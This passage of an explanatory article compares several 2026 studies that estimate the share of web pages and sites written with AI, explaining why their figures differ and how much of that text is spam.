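*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, provides some independent support for a real increase. The study also used open Pangram, which Pew checked by running 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector. The commercial detector flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT and showed a similar rise. But both detectors come from the same company, so they may share some mistakes.

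### Dog walkers and rabbit breeders

Visokay and colleagues also sorted websites into six groups by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, and on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group.

The 27.5% is weak evidence of spam, because new spam sites usually have few links but so do the sites of most small organisations. The least connected group contains 90% of all domains, and most small organisations are in it or the group just above. The researchers' examples from these two groups include a Louisville dog-walking service, a Swedish rabbit breeder, a German hair salon and a pizza restaurant. Such businesses can't usually afford a copywriter, so a chatbot is an obvious way to fill a web page.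 The page brings in customers, so it would be worth having even without adverts.

Some spam will also be in the better-connected groups, for instance on lapsed domains that still have their old links.

The two least connected groups account for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021, only slightly more than their 70.5% share of the pages.

### Studies that ask other questions

Other researchers' estimates range from 7% to 50%, mostly because they counted different things. Bestvater and colleagues sampled English pages of any age. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers newly published articles. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examines pages that the Internet Archive had just saved for the first time. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looks for websites that consist mostly of AI text.

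| Study | Population | Unit | Method | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters, August 2026 | Page | Two detectors, corrected for errors | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Page | One detector, uncorrected | 10% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | Article | Average of three detectors | 50% |
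| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages newly archived by mid-2025 | Page | One detector, applied to the longest paragraph | 35% |
| *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* | Articles in 1,528 US newspapers, summer 2025 | Article | One detector | 9% |
| He and Govindan | Sites with at least 15 pages of English prose, archived 2020–2026 | Website | One detector, applied to 15 pages per site | 7% |

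The age of the pages explains much of the variation. Many web pages predate ChatGPT, so they can't contain its writing unless somebody has since changed them. When Bestvater and colleagues looked only at pages published after ChatGPT's release, their estimate rose from 10% to 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carried a publication date, and these probably include a larger share of blog posts and news stories than the web as a whole.

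The studies also set different thresholds for AI involvement. Graphite counts an article only if most of its text is AI-written or AI-assisted, while Visokay and colleagues include pages that AI has edited. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that many articles mix human and AI work, because a writer may use AI for the outline, the draft or the final edit. In the newspaper study, 5.2% of articles appeared to be AI-generated and 3.9% mixed.

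Some of the newspapers' AI text was routine. Advance Publications, which owns several American news sites, used AI in 81% of its weather reports. But the study also found made-up claims in 41% of the articles it classed as AI-generated. Even a sloppy article isn't spam, though, if the paper published it to inform its readers.

### Why 10% and 33% can both describe English pages

Bestvater and colleagues found AI text on 10% of English pages in July 2026. A month later, Visokay and colleagues put the figure at 33% for English-only pages. The gap needs explaining because both teams used Common Crawl and the same open detector.

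Much of the difference between estimates comes from what each team left out. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little text, which were about 42% of the archive. Counting those pages as human-written would have lowered their estimate of the AI share from 33% to about 19%, assuming English pages are typical.

The teams also treated errors differently. Pew's detector setting flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while the other team's flagged 4.5%, so Pew's was apparently stricter and would miss more AI text. Pew didn't correct for those misses. If its detector caught 70% of AI pages and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, correcting for both errors would raise an estimate from 10% to 13%.

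Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of pages if they had included every English page, as Pew did. They write that this range brackets Pew's 10%, but 10% is below it. Menus and footers, which Pew left in the text it tested, may account for some of the remaining gap between the two estimates.

### New articles and the whole web

Graphite reports that AI's share of new articles jumped to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release, then rose further and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. It suspects that publishers lost interest in AI articles when they found that these do badly in search. Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells marketing services, including help with search traffic.

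The plateau and the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues found across all pages can both be true. AI's share of the whole web can keep rising while its share of new pages stays the same, because the old pages are mostly human-made. Suppose a web has 1,000 pages, 100 of them AI-made, and people add 200 pages a year, half of them AI-made. The AI share rises from 10% to 16.7% after one year and 21.4% after two.

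But in this example the growth slows, from 6.7 points in the first year to 4.7 in the second, so a plateau in new articles can't explain growth that speeds up. AI may still be spreading through pages that aren't articles, such as product descriptions and the dog walker's list of services. Owners may also be rewriting old pages with AI, or publishing more pages each year. Some of the faster growth may also come from false alarms.

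AI text has spread more slowly than some people expected. Axios cites a 2022 report in which the European police agency Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Even among new English articles, AI generates only about half.

### Websites made mostly of AI text

The study by He and Govindan comes closest to measuring spam because it classifies whole sites, and a site with hardly any human writing is more suspicious than a single AI-written page. The researchers scored 15 pages from each site with the detector Binoculars, then used a simple classifier to label the site based on the distribution of scores. Using many pages cancels out some of the detector's mistakes. In tests, the method wrongly flagged about 0.1% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of AI-made ones.

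Of 117,069 sites, 7.3% consisted mostly of AI text. The share rose from 2% among sites that first appeared in the archive in late 2022 to 25% among those from early 2025, then dipped to 21% among those from early 2026.

The dip may not be real. In September 2026, the team made 67 new sites with the website builder Wix, and their method detected none of them. It also missed every site they made with several of the newest AI models. The correction formula can't fix this, because it can't estimate how much AI text there is from a detector that never detects any. Pangram's commercial detector recognised all the text they tested from the new Wix sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The researchers therefore treat their figures as minimums.

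They then used a language model to sort the sites by purpose. The table combines sites from Common Crawl with others the team found through Bing.

| Type of site | Share of 10,070 mostly AI sites | Share of 13,851 other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Service businesses | 36% | 29% |
| Articles and blogs | 29% | 23% |
| Online shops | 14% | 10% |
| Affiliate and search-marketing sites | 10% | 6% |
| Software companies | 3% | 3% |
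| Personal sites and organisations | 2% | 20% |
| Other | 6% | 8% |

The largest group is websites for businesses such as plumbers and clinics, often with an appointment form. About 80% of the mostly AI-generated sites from Common Crawl had a clear financial motive, but that figure includes these businesses, so it doesn't measure spam.

These figures give a very rough estimate of spam. If only the affiliate and search-marketing sites count as spam, it makes up about 0.7% of all the Common Crawl sites in the study. Counting every article and blog site as well raises this to 2.8%. Among sites that first appeared in early 2026, the range is 2% to 8%.

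The true figures could easily lie outside these ranges. The estimates may be too high because some affiliate sites contain honest reviews and some blogs are hobbies. They may be too low because the detector misses the newest AI text and ordinary businesses, such as plumbers, can also publish spam. The results also leave out most very small sites, since only about 9% of the sites the team first sampled had the 15 suitable pages it needed.

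Some of the sites are hard to see as anything but spam. The team found 18 that sent their advertising income to the same Google account. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to one invented author. Together they had more than 290,000 posts. This network would add 18 to a count of spam websites but could add more than 290,000 to a count of spam pages, so estimates of spam depend heavily on which unit a study uses.

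### Published, seen and paid

AI spam can be measured by its share of new material, of people's attention, or of the money collected. An imaginary month on a small web shows how different these shares can be.

| | Total | AI spam | Spam's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles published | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Visits | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Advert income | $515 | $20 | 4% |

Spam pages earn a larger share of the money than they get of the visits because they carry more adverts. A thousand visits bring in $20 on spam pages and $5 on other pages. Even so, the average spam article earns 10 cents, compared with 62 cents for other articles.

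If spam makes up 20% of new articles and spammers double their output without attracting more visitors, its share rises to 33%. Readers see no more spam than before and advertisers pay no more for it, so the spammers earn half as much per article. A steep rise in spam's share of new articles can therefore be a sign of saturation.

The best evidence is about how much AI material is published, which is far more than people see. On Deezer, AI songs made up half of new uploads at their peak but less than half a per cent of genuine listening. The amount published matters most to search engines, which have to sort through the pages, and to companies that train AI models on web text.

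There is less evidence about what people see on the web. In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 "how to" searches on Bing. For 64% of them, at least one of the top 20 results led to a mostly AI-generated site, and these sites ranked almost as high as others. But people don't necessarily see every result, and "how to" questions attract a lot of AI writing. In the Ahrefs study, mostly AI-generated pages held about 9% of the top three positions on Google. Neither figure separates spam from useful pages.

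PageRank offers another rough guide, because it estimates how much time a person who clicked links at random would spend on each site. The best-connected group has about 4% of pages but would get 30% of that person's time. Weighting the results from Visokay and colleagues by PageRank would lower the share of AI text from 24% to between 16% and 21%. Real people search and scroll through feeds instead of clicking at random, so their exposure could be quite different.

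Payment is the hardest to measure because the accounts are private, and DoubleVerify's advert requests don't show what advertisers paid. Researchers He and Govindan found Google's AdSense adverts on 17% of sites with mostly AI-generated content and 12% of other sites, but couldn't see what the adverts earned. The more selective advertising networks appeared less often on the AI sites, which suggests that many AI sites have to accept lower prices.

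The income from AI spam doesn't always match the size of its audience. Michael Smith collected millions for songs that almost nobody heard. The researchers He and Govindan found 32 nearly identical AI-written sites with no adverts, which linked to businesses that pay a Russian network for links to improve their search rankings. They also found about 1,500 AI-written article and blog sites, on subjects such as gemstones and bird care, with no visible source of income. Some may be hobbies, and others may belong to people who hope to make money from them but haven't yet.
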